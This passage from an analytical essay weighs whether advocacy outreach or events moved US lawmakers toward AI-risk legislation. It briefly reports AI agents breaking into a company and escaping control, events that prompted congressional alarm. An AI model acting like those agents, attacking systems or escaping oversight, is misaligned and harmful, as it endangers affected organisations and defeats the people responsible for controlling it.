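But members can become concerned without a briefing. Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer is taking a master's in machine learning at 75. Bill Foster, whom the reviewer considered the best informed member of Congress, used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s. Brad Sherman had been worried since 2007. Moran did hear Beall testify, but already knew enough to ask about automated AI research. A proper test of outreach would need the names of the members campaigners met and the dates of the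 meetings. ControlAI's total for its American briefings includes neither, and the evidence for most other known contacts is anecdotal.

Sanders is the best evidence that outreach prepared politicians to act. He met Yudkowsky and Soares early in the year and was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, which is close to what they want. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the announcement, because it came later. The break-in may have, since Sanders cited it. The meeting may have influenced what he asked for, and the break-in may have influenced when he asked for it. But he was already hostile to the big technology companies, and he also cited their leaders' admission that they were losing control. Casar, who wasn't on the January list, may have joined Sanders because he is a close ally. That would be the kind of influence between colleagues that Zelizer measured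 among officemates.

Outreach explains the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill poorly. None of the three senators was on the January list, and their bill concentrated on biological and nuclear catastrophe. Anthropic is the only outside organisation that the July report credits with affecting the bill's progress, though advocates who prefer to start with familiar dangers might claim some influence on it.

### What the insiders added

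The response to Coxon looks much larger than the response to the break-in, although he only described a danger and the agents had attacked a company. This supports the idea that insiders are unusually persuasive. His claim was not new, since heads of AI companies had signed the 2023 statement and MIRI had been saying much worse for years. But he had given up money to say it, and colleagues who still had their jobs agreed with him, so a sceptical member of Congress could not easily dismiss it as marketing.

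The comparison is biased against the break-in, though. Congress was in recess for August, and members had not yet returned to Washington when Coxon posted. Some of what looked like a response to him may have been a delayed response to the summer's events. Members had also already learned that AI agents could escape, which must have made his warning easier to believe. If he had resigned in May, the story might have lasted only a day.

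The top Democrat on a House committee told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn about the subject, so support for such a committee can't be taken as a sign of fear.

Legislators' own explanations don't show whether outreach or events moved them either. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the rogue agents, Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions, and Hickenlooper cited warnings from AI experts. None credited a campaign group, but an American politician has little reason to say that a lobbyist changed their mind. Campaigners also quote insiders and cite the same incidents, as the September letter to the Senate shows, so a staffer who quotes Coxon may have got the quotation from an advocate.

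Elissa Slotkin's case shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In January the reviewer described her as mostly concerned about losing an AI race to China. By December Newsweek was reporting that she wanted a pause and a joint committee like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Three shocks and an election in which AI was a campaign issue came between those dates, and she may also have been briefed. Any of these could have changed her position, and the election might have done so without changing her view of the danger.

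The events and the insiders' warnings probably explain most of the timing and why so many members spoke up at once. Outreach may partly explain why Sanders went as far as a ban, and it may have helped keep a few other members interested until their colleagues became interested too. There is much less evidence that it influenced the senators whose bill had a realistic chance.

None of this led Congress to pass a law before the election. The House had four working days left when the September panic began, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. One critic complained that the Senate Commerce Committee then had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.
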